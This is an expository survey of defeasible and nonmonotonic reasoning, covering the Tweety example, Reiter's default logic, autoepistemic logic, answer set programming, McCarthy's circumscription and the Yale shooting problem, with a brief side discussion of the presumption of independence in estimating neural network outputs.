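# Defeasible and Nonmonotonic Reasoning in Logic, Philosophy and Classical AI

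## What it means for a conclusion to be withdrawn

Defeasible reasoning supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so a reasoner may have to withdraw the conclusion on learning more, even though every premise is still true. In the standard example, someone who knows that Tweety is a bird, and that birds usually fly, concludes that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, they have to withdraw the conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. If Tweety had turned out to be a stuffed toy, the premise that Tweety is a bird would have been false, and withdrawing the conclusion would have been ordinary correction of an error.

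Philosophers have discussed defeasible reasoning since Aristotle. Moral philosophers, lawyers and epistemologists supplied much of its vocabulary in the mid-twentieth century, and around 1980 artificial intelligence researchers began to build formal systems for it.

### Strict rules, defaults and monotonicity

The Tweety example mixes two kinds of rule. "Penguins are birds" is a strict rule, which has no exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default, which normally holds but allows exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also treats "penguins don't fly" as a default, so two lines of reasoning about Tweety reach opposite conclusions. One goes from penguin to bird to flying, and the other goes directly from penguin to not flying. Most people prefer the rule about the narrower class, a preference logicians call specificity.

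A default need not be a claim about frequencies. On Nicholas Asher and Francis Pelletier's account, "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless. Theories differ on whether defaults are nonetheless ultimately statistical.

Deductive logic has no room for what happened to Tweety. Write A ⊢ q when the sentence q follows deductively from the set of sentences A. Deduction is monotonic, which means:

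If A ⊢ q, and B contains everything in A, then B ⊢ q.

In classical logic, if a sentence q follows from a set of sentences A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains A. As John McCarthy pointed out in *Circumscription* (1980), one of the founding papers of the field, a proof of q from A is also a proof of q from B, because all its premises are in B. The claim also holds when "follows from" is defined by meaning. On that definition, q follows from A if q is true in every model of A, that is, in every situation where all the sentences of A are true. Adding premises can only rule out models, so every model of B is also a model of A, and q is true in it.

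A nonmonotonic consequence relation, for which logicians often write A |~ q, lacks this property. Against the background of the rules about birds and penguins,

{Tweety is a bird} |~ Tweety flies,

but the conclusion no longer follows from {Tweety is a bird, Tweety is a penguin}.

Rewriting "birds fly" as a strict deductive rule makes it either inconsistent with the facts or nearly useless. "All birds fly" contradicts the facts about penguins, and classical logic derives every sentence from a contradiction. "Every bird that is not a penguin, a kiwi, an ostrich and so on flies" is consistent, but we can't use it to conclude that Tweety flies until we have proved that Tweety belongs to none of the exceptional classes, and the list of those classes has no natural end.

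A reasoner can also withdraw the conclusion of a valid deduction. Suppose a long legal code contains, many pages apart, the clauses "p and q" and "not p". A careful reader may deduce q from the first clause, then withdraw it after discovering that the second contradicts that clause. The encyclopedia calls this corrective reasoning. It falls outside the definition of defeasible inference given above, because that definition concerns premises that stay true and these two clauses cannot both be true.

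### From Aristotle to artificial intelligence

Aristotle reserved strict deduction for scientific understanding, which starts from definitions that hold universally. He held that people in practical life rely on generalizations that are true only "for the most part", and his *Topics* is a large collection of such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, later logicians seem to have attended only to deduction until well into the twentieth century.

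Interest revived outside logic with Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross considered a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Kant's view, as Ross described it, allowed no exception to the duty to keep promises, while G. E. Moore's made producing good the only duty. Ross thought that neither fitted what people really believe, and introduced the idea of a prima facie duty, an act that would be a duty proper if it were not also an act of some other morally significant kind. Keeping the promise and relieving distress are both prima facie duties, but in this case relieving distress is more pressing. Ross half apologized for the term "prima facie" because it suggests an appearance that may prove illusory, whereas the promise is a real feature of the situation and still counts in favor of keeping the appointment,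 even when something else counts for more. By contrast, once we know that Tweety is a penguin, the fact that Tweety is a bird no longer seems to give any reason to expect flight.

The word "defeasible" came from law. At a 1949 meeting of the Aristotelian Society, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still not be one, because a further circumstance, such as duress, defeats the claim. The judge also has to decide on whatever facts the two parties choose to present. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, called Hart's paper perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. The paper was poorly received and eventually "disavowed", but by Loui's account even its critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of it.

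Roderick Chisholm brought the idea into the theory of knowledge in the 1950s. A person who has the visual experience of something red (who is "appeared to redly", in his phrase) may presume that something red is there. The presumption lapses if the person learns that all the light in the room is red. John Pollock later developed this into a general theory of reasons and the defeaters that rebut or undercut them.

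McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met the same need in an engineering problem. In 1969 they described the situation calculus, a logical language in which a program could reason about the results of its actions. To prove that a plan to look up a telephone number and then dial it will work, the program has to establish that the caller still has a telephone after consulting the directory, and that the other person is still at home. A description of looking up numbers entails neither fact. A programmer can add both by hand, but n kinds of action and m conditions that might change can require up to m × n such statements. For 100 actions and 500 conditions that is 50,000 statements, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a condition unchanged. The frame problem is the problem of expressing what an event leaves unchanged without such a list. The obvious remedy is a default of inertia, under which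 the program assumes that conditions persist unless something changes them.

The qualification problem concerns what an action needs in order to succeed. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of crossing a river by boat. A natural rule would be that people who get into a boat, propel it across and get out are then on the other shore. But the boat may leak, the oars may be missing, or they may not fit the rowlocks. Amending the rule for one exception leaves others, and no one can list them all in advance. McCarthy wanted to state that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then to presume that nothing does. He suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, but conceded that nobody had fully carried out the reduction.

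In his 1980 paper, McCarthy illustrated the point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking upstream and using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told to forget bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. Suppose one adds to the puzzle the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak." The addition undermines the intended solution without contradicting anything in the original text, just as adding "Tweety is a penguin" undermines the inference that Tweety can fly.

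McCarthy considered treating the bridge as merely improbable, but rejected the idea. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities. This is a fair description of how people read puzzles, but several of the main accounts of defaults still depend on probability.

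### Probability, expectation and independence

An aviary holds 100 birds. Ninety fly and ten do not, and five of those ten are penguins. If a visitor picks a bird at random, the probability that it flies, P(flies), is 0.9.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A among the cases where B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For the penguins this gives P(flies | penguin) = 0/0.05 = 0. Adding one condition lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0, so new information can eliminate a high conditional probability, whereas a deductive conclusion still follows when information is added. The order of the two terms also matters. Every penguin is flightless, so P(flightless | penguin) = 1, but only half the flightless birds are penguins, so P(penguin | flightless) = 0.5.

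Two events are independent when learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other where it was. Equivalently,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Suppose 40 of the birds wear a leg ring, and 36 of those 40 fly. Then P(flies | ringed) = 36/40 = 0.9, the same as for the whole aviary, and P(ringed and flies) = 0.36 = 0.4 × 0.9, so ringing and flying are independent. Being a penguin and flying are dependent, because multiplying their probabilities would give 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or between four and five flying penguins, and there are none.

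The expectation of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Let X and Y each be 1 or 3 with equal probability, so E[X] = E[Y] = 2. The expectation of their product depends on how X and Y are related.

| Relation between X and Y | Equally likely pairs (X, Y) | E[X + Y] | E[XY] | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
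| Y always equals X | (1, 1), (3, 3) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Y is high when X is low | (1, 3), (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The average of the sum is 4 in every row. Averages of sums never require any assumption about how the quantities are related, and averages of products do. The last column holds the covariance, which is the difference between the true average of the product and the product of the averages:

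E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov[X, Y].

Estimating E[XY] as E[X] E[Y], as if X and Y were independent, gives an error equal to their covariance. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use this identity as a starting point in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where they track such terms through a neural network. A covariance of zero does not prove independence. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then E[XY] and E[X] E[Y] are both zero, so the covariance is zero even though X completely determines Y.

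In the aviary example, someone had counted the ringed birds that fly, but often nobody has made such a count and nobody can. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe what mathematicians commonly do in such cases. When they have no information about how X and Y are related, they use E[X] E[Y] as their best guess at E[XY], and they revise the guess if they later notice a relation. This presumption of independence is a default in much the same sense as "birds fly", except that it yields a number.

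### New facts and unnoticed consequences

In Tweety's case, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion after learning a new fact. The reasoner could not have worked out that Tweety is a penguin just by thinking longer about the premise that Tweety is a bird, because someone had to look or be told.

A conclusion can also be withdrawn when no new fact arrives. Christiano and colleagues give an example from arithmetic, which asks how many pairs of neighboring whole numbers, x and x + 1, are both prime. A number picked at random from 1 to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N equal to one million, that is roughly 7 percent. If one presumes that the primality of x and the primality of x + 1 are independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², and there should be about 5,200 such pairs below a million. The same kind of argument concludes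 with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. That conclusion is withdrawn once someone notices that one of any two neighboring numbers is even and that 2 is the only even prime, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair. The probability of 1 accounted only for chance variation among events presumed independent, not for a relation between them that nobody had yet noticed.

The estimate about the primes was withdrawn without new information, when someone used a fact that was available from the start, that every second number is even. Pollock called withdrawal through new information synchronic, and withdrawal through further analysis of the same premises diachronic. The logician Diderik Batens calls these external and internal dynamics. Monotonicity, as defined above, compares a set of premises with a larger set, so it bears on the external kind, which most of the literature has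 studied.

Both kinds of withdrawal matter for a question about neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up the outputs of earlier units, multiplied by fixed weights, and then applies a simple function such as replacing negative totals with zero. To find a network's average output, people usually run it on many sample inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average from the weights instead, without running the network, for plain layered networks with random weights. Suppose someone tries this on a tiny network whose input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit is on, with output 1, when the input is positive, and another is on when the input is negative. A final unit outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Each of the first two units is on half the time, so the estimator,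 assuming the two are independent, puts the average output at ½ × ½ = ¼. The estimator then looks at the weights again, sees that the two units respond to opposite signs of the same input and can never be on together, and revises the estimate to 0. The estimator had the weights from the start, but ¼ was a reasonable estimate before anyone had compared them.

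## Default logic and its extensions

Default logic keeps classical logic for what is certain and adds inference rules for what normally holds. Reiter (1979) proposed it in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* for reasoning about situations we can describe only incompletely, and treated its conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The journal version appeared in 1980, in the same special issue as McCarthy's paper on circumscription.

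A default rule has the form

A : B / C

where A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the consequent. A reasoner who believes A, and whose beliefs do not contradict B, may conclude C. "Birds fly" becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x).

In words, if x is a bird and nothing we believe rules out that x flies, we conclude that x flies. A rule may also have several justifications, or no prerequisite. A default theory consists of a set W of sentences that the reasoner takes as certain and a set D of defaults.

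### Extensions as fixed points

The condition that nothing we believe contradicts B is hard to apply because our beliefs include the conclusions of other defaults, and we may not have drawn all of those yet. If we apply a default now, a later step may produce a sentence that contradicts B. Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of beliefs, test the justifications against it, and check whether the theory then yields exactly that set.

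For a guess S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U that meets three conditions:

1. U contains W.
2. U contains every sentence that follows deductively from U.
3. If A : B / C is a default in D, A is in U, and ¬B is not in S, then C is in U.

A set E is an extension of the theory if it is a fixed point of Γ, that is, if Γ(E) = E.

Condition 3 requires the prerequisite to be in U, so the reasoner must have derived it, whereas the justification requires only that ¬B be missing from the guess. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, show why an extension cannot be defined simply as a minimal set that contains W and is closed under deduction and the defaults. Suppose W is empty and the only default concludes b if a is consistent. The consequences of ¬a form such a set, because ¬a prevents the default from applying, yet nothing in the theory supports ¬a. Reiter's definition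 excludes this set because, if we guess it, Γ returns only the logical truths, which do not include ¬a.

Reiter also proved that every extension consists of W, the consequents of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these. A theory with n defaults therefore has at most 2ⁿ candidate extensions.

### Three theories worked through

Write Cn(X) for the set of all deductive consequences of X. In the simplest Tweety theory, W contains only bird(Tweety), and the only default is the one about birds. There are two candidates:

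S₁ = Cn({bird(Tweety)})

S₂ = Cn({bird(Tweety), flies(Tweety)})

The computation of Γ(S₁) starts with bird(Tweety). The prerequisite holds and S₁ does not contain ¬flies(Tweety), so condition 3 adds flies(Tweety). The result is S₂ rather than S₁, so S₁ is not an extension. Computing Γ(S₂) takes the same steps and gives S₂ again, so S₂, which contains flies(Tweety), is the only extension.

If W also contains the fact that Tweety is a penguin and a strict rule that penguins do not fly, then ¬flies(Tweety) follows from W alone. If we guess Cn(W), the default cannot apply and Γ returns Cn(W), which is therefore an extension. The other candidate adds flies(Tweety), which makes it inconsistent, so it contains every sentence, including ¬flies(Tweety). The default again cannot apply, and Γ returns Cn(W), so this candidate is not an extension. Cn(W) is therefore the only extension, and in it Tweety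 does not fly.

If "penguins don't fly" is itself a default, the theory has two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. Default logic has no built-in preference for the default about the narrower class. Whoever writes the rules has to add the exception to the bird default, for instance by changing its justification to "x flies and is not a penguin", or use a later variant that ranks defaults by priority.

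The Nixon diamond is a conflict in which neither class is narrower. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both. Let p be "Nixon is a pacifist". W contains quaker(Nixon) and republican(Nixon), and the defaults for Nixon are

quaker(Nixon) : p / p

republican(Nixon) : ¬p / ¬p

With two defaults there are four candidates.

| Guess S | Defaults that can apply | Γ(S) | Extension? |
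|---|---|---|---|
| Cn(W) | both | every sentence | no |
| Cn(W and p) | Quaker default | Cn(W and p) | yes |
| Cn(W and ¬p) | Republican default | Cn(W and ¬p) | yes |
| Every sentence | neither | Cn(W) | no |

A theory can also have no extension at all. Let W be empty, and let the only default be

: p / ¬p

which concludes ¬p from the consistency of p. If we guess a set without ¬p, the default applies and Γ returns a set with ¬p. If we guess Cn({¬p}), the default cannot apply, and Γ returns a set without ¬p. No guess comes back unchanged. The damage also spreads: adding this default to the first Tweety theory would leave that theory without an extension too, although p has nothing to do with birds.

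### Why normal defaults always yield an extension

A default is normal if its justification and its consequent are the same sentence, as in "bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)". Every theory whose defaults are all normal has an extension, and we can build one step by step.

If W is consistent, an extension for a set of normal defaults can be built in steps. The process puts the defaults in some order and starts with Cn(W). Each step takes the first default whose prerequisite is already in the set and whose consequent is new to the set and consistent with it, then adds the consequent and everything that follows. The set stays consistent, so once it contains a consequent B, it can never come to contain ¬B, and no later step can undermine the check that allowed B to be added. When no default can add anything more, the set is an extension. If there are infinitely many defaults, the process may never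 stop, but for a suitable order the union of all the steps is an extension. If W is inconsistent, the only extension contains every sentence. The argument fails for ": p / ¬p" because that default checks one sentence and adds another.

Applying defaults in different orders can produce different extensions. In the Nixon diamond, applying the Quaker default first gives an extension in which Nixon is a pacifist, and applying the Republican default first gives one in which he is not. Adding normal defaults to a normal theory may enlarge an existing extension but never destroys it, although adding facts to W can. Reiter gave a complete proof theory for normal defaults. Normal defaults are not enough for every purpose, since the repaired bird rule, with its exception for penguins, is not normal.

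### Sceptical and credulous consequence

When a theory has several extensions, we need a further rule for what to conclude. A sentence is a credulous consequence if it belongs to at least one extension, and a sceptical consequence if it belongs to all of them. "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" are both credulous consequences of the Nixon theory, and neither is a sceptical one. Since they contradict each other, we can't accept all the credulous consequences together. Credulous reasoning is still useful in planning or diagnosis, where, as Brewka and colleagues point out, each extension can represent a different solution and one solution may be all we want.

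Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, object to the way default logic handles Nixon. In their version, most Quakers are doves, most Republicans are hawks, nobody is both, and some people are neither. Default logic again gives two extensions, one with Nixon as a dove and one with Nixon as a hawk. But anyone who knows that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican knows in advance that at least one of the defaults fails for him, and perhaps both do. They think it more rational to apply neither. Sceptical reasoning doesn't fully meet the objection, because "Nixon is a hawk or a dove" holds in both extensions, so even the sceptic rules out that he is neither. (Logicians call a conclusion that different extensions reach by different routes a floating conclusion.)

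Default logic can also conclude too little. Suppose most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and we know only that Boris is Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to conclude that his hair is blond or black. But we do not know which nationality he has, so neither default has its prerequisite. Denecker and colleagues note that one would have to add a separate default for the combined case. Default logic also lacks cautious monotonicity, so adding one of its own sceptical conclusions to W can remove others.

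### Reasoning from one's own ignorance

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, devised autoepistemic logic for inferences that an ideally rational agent makes by reasoning about its own beliefs. In Moore's example, a person concludes that they have no older brother because they know of none and would know if they had one.

The logic adds an operator L, where LP means "I believe P". Given a set of premises A, a stable expansion is a set of beliefs T such that

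T = Cn(A ∪ {LP : P is in T} ∪ {¬LP : P is not in T}).

In words, T contains exactly what follows from the premises together with a full and accurate record of what the agent does and does not believe. Let s be "I have a sister", and let the only premise be s → Ls, "if I have a sister, I believe that I do". Nothing supports s, so s is not in T. The record therefore includes ¬Ls, which together with the premise implies ¬s. If we add s as a premise, the new expansion contains s and Ls but not ¬s.

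The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sister inference defeasible, but Moore denied that purely autoepistemic reasoning is defeasible. A person who discovers an unknown sister also discovers that "if I had a sister, I would know" was false when they relied on it. Moore was right under the definition of defeasible inference used so far, which requires the premises to stay true. The reasoning is nonmonotonic because what L refers to changes with the agent's beliefs, much as "I am hungry" can be true at noon and false at one. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) connects the logic with an old puzzle about the first person. "P is true, but I don't believe P" is very odd to say, while "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is perfectly ordinary.

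A default A : B / C has a natural autoepistemic translation, proposed by Kurt Konolige in 1988:

LA ∧ ¬L¬B → C.

The two logics nevertheless treat self-supporting beliefs differently. From the premise LP → P, "if I believe P, then P is true", Moore's definition allows an expansion that contains P, since an agent who already believes P can use the premise to justify the belief. Reiter's definition rules out this circularity because a rule's prerequisite must be derived before the rule applies. Denecker and colleagues suggest that Moore's version may suit cases like the placebo effect, where believing that one will get better helps to make it true. They also show that, once autoepistemic logic excludes self-supporting beliefs, the translation matches Reiter's extensions exactly.

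From this they argue that Reiter's logic was never a logic of defaults in the sense of "most birds fly". They read it as replacing that sentence with "any bird not known to be flightless flies", which is false if a single flightless bird goes unrecognized, even if 95 percent of birds fly. They find the logic better suited to conventions, such as a customs database that records a passenger's nationality only when it is not American. A defender of Reiter could answer that a default rule is permission to form a belief, so it cannot be false in the way a claim about birds can. But that answer doesn't resolve the Nixon and Boris examples, where the rules permit too much or too little.

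### The cost of checking consistency

To apply a default, we must establish that ¬B does not follow from what we believe. In first-order logic, the standard logic with "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof if a sentence follows from given premises, but may run forever if it does not. As a result, no procedure can find every default conclusion, even with unlimited time.

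The problem becomes decidable in propositional logic, where sentences are built from a fixed stock of simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". Solving it can still take a lot of computation. Computer scientists class a problem as NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even though finding one may take a long search, as with a large sudoku grid. In 1992 Georg Gottlob showed that propositional default logic belongs one level higher, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where checking a proposed solution can itself require solving a problem as hard as those in NP.

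Reasoning in default logic is hard because there are many combinations of defaults to search, more than a billion for just thirty defaults, and because checking each one involves consistency tests that are themselves hard. According to Brewka and colleagues, even a machine that answered every question of classical logic in a single step would face a search as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Stillman (1992) proved in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* that deciding credulous and sceptical consequence is just as hard when every default is normal, although an extension is then certain to exist. All these results concern the worst case, but default logic can also express some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly than classical logic can.

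### Answer set programming

Answer set programming lowers the cost by restricting what the rules can contain. A basic rule has the form

c ← a, not b

where a, b and c are simple statements. It means that c holds if a holds and the program gives no way to derive b, so it corresponds to the default a : ¬b / c. A program for Tweety needs two rules:

flies(x) ← bird(x), not abnormal(x)

abnormal(x) ← penguin(x)

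In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the solutions of such programs, which they called stable models. The definition is again a guess followed by a check. One guesses a set of simple statements, deletes every rule that has "not b" for some b in the guess, and deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The rules that are left contain no negation, so one can apply them until nothing new appears. If the result equals the guess, the guess is a stable model. In *A Context for Belief Revision*, Marek, Nerode and Remmel list these models alongside Reiter's extensions as ways to represent an agent's beliefs.

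Suppose Tweety is a bird and we guess {bird, flies}. The guess does not contain "abnormal", so we drop the "not abnormal" condition from the flying rule, leaving "flies ← bird". Applying this rule gives {bird, flies}, which matches the guess, so the guess is a stable model. If Tweety is also a penguin, the only stable model is {bird, penguin, abnormal}.

The check is now quick because it no longer requires a general consistency test. Only finding the right guess remains hard, and deciding whether a basic program without variables has a stable model is NP-complete, one level below default logic. Solvers such as clingo, developed at the University of Potsdam, first replace variables with the objects in the problem, then search for stable models using techniques from propositional logic solvers.

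The rule "p ← not p" has no stable model, for the same reason that ": p / ¬p" has no extension. Programmers put this to use. In a timetabling program, each stable model can represent one possible timetable, and the rule

bad ← clash, not bad

removes every timetable in which two classes clash. If there is a clash, the rule reduces to "bad ← not bad" and the guess fails. If there is none, the rule has no effect.

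## Circumscription and the assumption that little is abnormal

Default logic adds new rules of inference to classical logic. McCarthy's circumscription keeps the classical rules and changes which models matter. A reasoner looks at all the models of what they know, keeps those in which as few things as possible are abnormal, and believes whatever is true in every model that remains. "Birds fly" becomes an ordinary sentence with an abnormality predicate, ab:

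bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x).

In words, a bird that is not abnormal flies. In classical logic, we can't use this sentence to conclude that Tweety flies until we have proved that Tweety is not abnormal. In circumscription, we assume that nothing is abnormal unless it has to be, which supplies the missing premise.

### Minimal models and what may vary

Suppose Tweety is the only object and is a bird. The sentence above rules out the case where Tweety is normal but cannot fly, leaving three models.

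| Model | Is Tweety abnormal? | Does Tweety fly? |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | no | yes |
| M₂ | yes | yes |
| M₃ | yes | no |

A model is minimal if no comparable model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own. In his 1980 paper, McCarthy compared two models only if they agreed on every predicate except the one being minimized. Under this rule, M₂ is not minimal, because M₁ is comparable to it and has a smaller set of abnormal things. M₃ is the only model in which Tweety doesn't fly, so it isn't comparable to either of the others. M₁ and M₃ are therefore both minimal, and we can't conclude that Tweety flies.

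McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, removed this obstacle by letting chosen predicates vary during the minimization. If "flies" may vary, M₁ is also preferred to M₃ and is the only minimal model, so Tweety flies. McCarthy compared this to a minimization problem in calculus, with one quantity to minimize (here ab), some variables to adjust ("flies") and some fixed parameters ("bird").

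### The circumscription formula

Circumscription can also be written as a single sentence. Let A(ab, flies) stand for everything we know, joined by "and". Minimizing ab while "flies" varies gives

A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [ A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀x(ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x(ab(x) → ab′(x)) ].

Its parts mean the following:

- A(ab, flies): everything we knew still holds.
- ∀ab′ ∀flies′: take any other way of choosing which things are abnormal and which things fly. "Bird" has no such quantifier, so it stays fixed.
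- A(ab′, flies′): suppose this alternative also fits everything we know.
- ∀x(ab′(x) → ab(x)): suppose too that everything abnormal in the alternative is already abnormal.
- ∀x(ab(x) → ab′(x)): then everything abnormal is also abnormal in the alternative, so the alternative has not managed with fewer abnormal things.

The formula belongs to second-order logic because it quantifies over predicates as well as objects. To draw a conclusion from it, we choose a useful alternative. For Tweety, let ab′ be true of nothing and flies′ true of exactly the birds. McCarthy called this kind of choice "wishful thinking". The alternative fits what we know, since Tweety is still a bird and every bird now flies, and it adds no abnormal things. The formula then implies that ab is true of nothing either, so by ordinary logic Tweety flies.

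If we add that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies, the old alternative no longer satisfies the axioms, because in it penguins fly. We can instead let ab′ be true of the penguins and flies′ of the birds that are not penguins. It follows that only penguins are abnormal, and every penguin is abnormal because it is a bird that doesn't fly. Tweety and the other penguins therefore don't fly, and all other birds do.

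Letting the wrong predicates vary can lead to unwanted conclusions. Suppose we know the rules about penguins but have not yet heard that Tweety is one, and we let "penguin" vary along with "flies". Having no penguins then minimizes the number of abnormal things, so we would conclude that penguins don't exist. McCarthy noticed that some of his own circumscriptions ruled out ostriches in the same way. He suggested giving a program a "policy" database that listed what to minimize and what to vary, though he found the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

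### Aspects and exceptions

A bird that can't fly should still be presumed to have feathers, so a single label "abnormal" is too coarse. McCarthy attached abnormality to aspects of a thing instead. Write ab₁ for being abnormal in the respect that matters to the bird rule, and ab₂ for the penguin rule, which we now treat as a default:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab₂(x) → ¬flies(x)

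If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety must be abnormal in one respect or the other, and minimization doesn't favor either. Circumscription, like default logic, therefore has no built-in preference for the narrower class. To fix this, McCarthy added the axiom penguin(x) → ab₁(x), which he called a cancellation of inheritance. It stops us from using the bird rule to show that penguins can fly, without stating that they can't, which is how an undercutting defeater works. One can also rank the abnormalities and minimize some before others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such priorities ad hoc because they come from outside the definition of consequence.

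### The case for minimizing abnormality

Circumscription is attractive because its conclusions have a clear meaning, namely that they are true in all the minimal models. McCarthy proved in 1980 that anything derived from the circumscription of a predicate holds in all of them. Nobody has to guess a set of beliefs and test whether it reproduces itself. The assumptions are also explicit, so a critic can object to a particular predicate on the list of those minimized.

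Circumscription handles the case of Boris, who is Swedish or Japanese, better than default logic. In every minimal model nothing about his hair is abnormal, so it is blond in the models where he is Swedish and black in those where he is Japanese. It follows that his hair is blond or black. Adding a conclusion to the premises also never removes other conclusions in circumscription, whereas it can in default logic.

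A conflict between defaults does not block unrelated conclusions. Nixon must be abnormal as a Quaker or as a Republican, and nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist. But suppose we add that Republicans are normally conservative and that Quakers normally affirm rather than swear an oath. McCarthy points out in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) that the same circumscription then implies that Nixon is conservative and affirms. McCarthy wanted a large database to answer the questions it could and leave the rest unanswered.

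McCarthy was less satisfied with the result for a man whose wife lives in Vancouver and whose employer is in Toronto. One rule says that people normally live in the same city as their spouse, and another that they normally live in the same city as their employer. Minimizing abnormality leads to the conclusion that the man lives in one of the two cities, but McCarthy thought that someone who breaks one of these rules is more likely to break the other. Denecker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the conclusion that Nixon is a hawk or a dove. McCarthy suggested using one abnormality for both rules, so that once either fails, we conclude nothing about where the man lives.

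The circumscription formula has a clear meaning, but it is hard to compute with because second-order logic has no complete proof procedure. In many common-sense domains, though, the formula is equivalent to a first-order one. *Computing Circumscription Revisited* (1997) gives an algorithm that finds the first-order version for a wide class of theories, although it sometimes fails even when one exists.

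### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would also solve the frame problem, the problem of stating what an event leaves unchanged. One axiom would cover every fact f, event e and situation s:

true(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → true(f, result(e, s)).

If a fact f is true before an event e, and nothing about e is abnormal with respect to f, then f is still true afterwards. Minimizing the abnormality predicate ab should then limit changes to those we have reason to expect.

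Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a small example that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. A revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). A person, whom later writers named Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. The axioms are:

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation, S₀.
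2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves Fred dead, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. Facts persist through events unless something is abnormal, as in the formula above.

The axioms don't connect waiting with any change, so we expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But the axioms have two minimal models.

| | Expected model | Unexpected model |
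|---|---|---|
| S₀ | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends Fred's life | waiting unloads the gun |

In the unexpected model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This model satisfies all four axioms because axiom 3 applies only to a loaded gun, and axiom 4 allows the gun to become unloaded if we count the wait as abnormal.

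Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun stays loaded through the wait, the shooting is abnormal by axiom 3, and if it doesn't, the wait is abnormal by axiom 4. Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality, but a different one, so neither set of abnormal things contains the other. Counting abnormalities wouldn't decide between the models either, since both have one. Circumscription therefore implies only that Fred is either alive or dead in S₃.

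We can easily miss the unexpected model because we tend to reason forward in time. We assume that loading and waiting are normal, find that the gun is still loaded, and accept that the shooting will be abnormal. But we can also reason backward from the shooting, assume that it is normal, infer that the gun wasn't loaded, and accept that the wait was abnormal. Minimization doesn't take the order of events into account, so both lines of reasoning are equally good. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in default logic, using only the normal default that concludes ¬ab(f, e, s) whenever it is consistent. They also reproduced the problem in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic and in a different notation for time.

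With Nixon, having no answer seemed reasonable. Here nearly everyone thinks there is a right answer, and the logic doesn't give it.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair, proposed in Shoham's *Chronological Ignorance* (1986), is a logic that in effect prefers models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. The gun's unloading would occur before Fred's death, so the logic prefers the expected model, in which Fred dies. Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription can express a similar preference in a formula.

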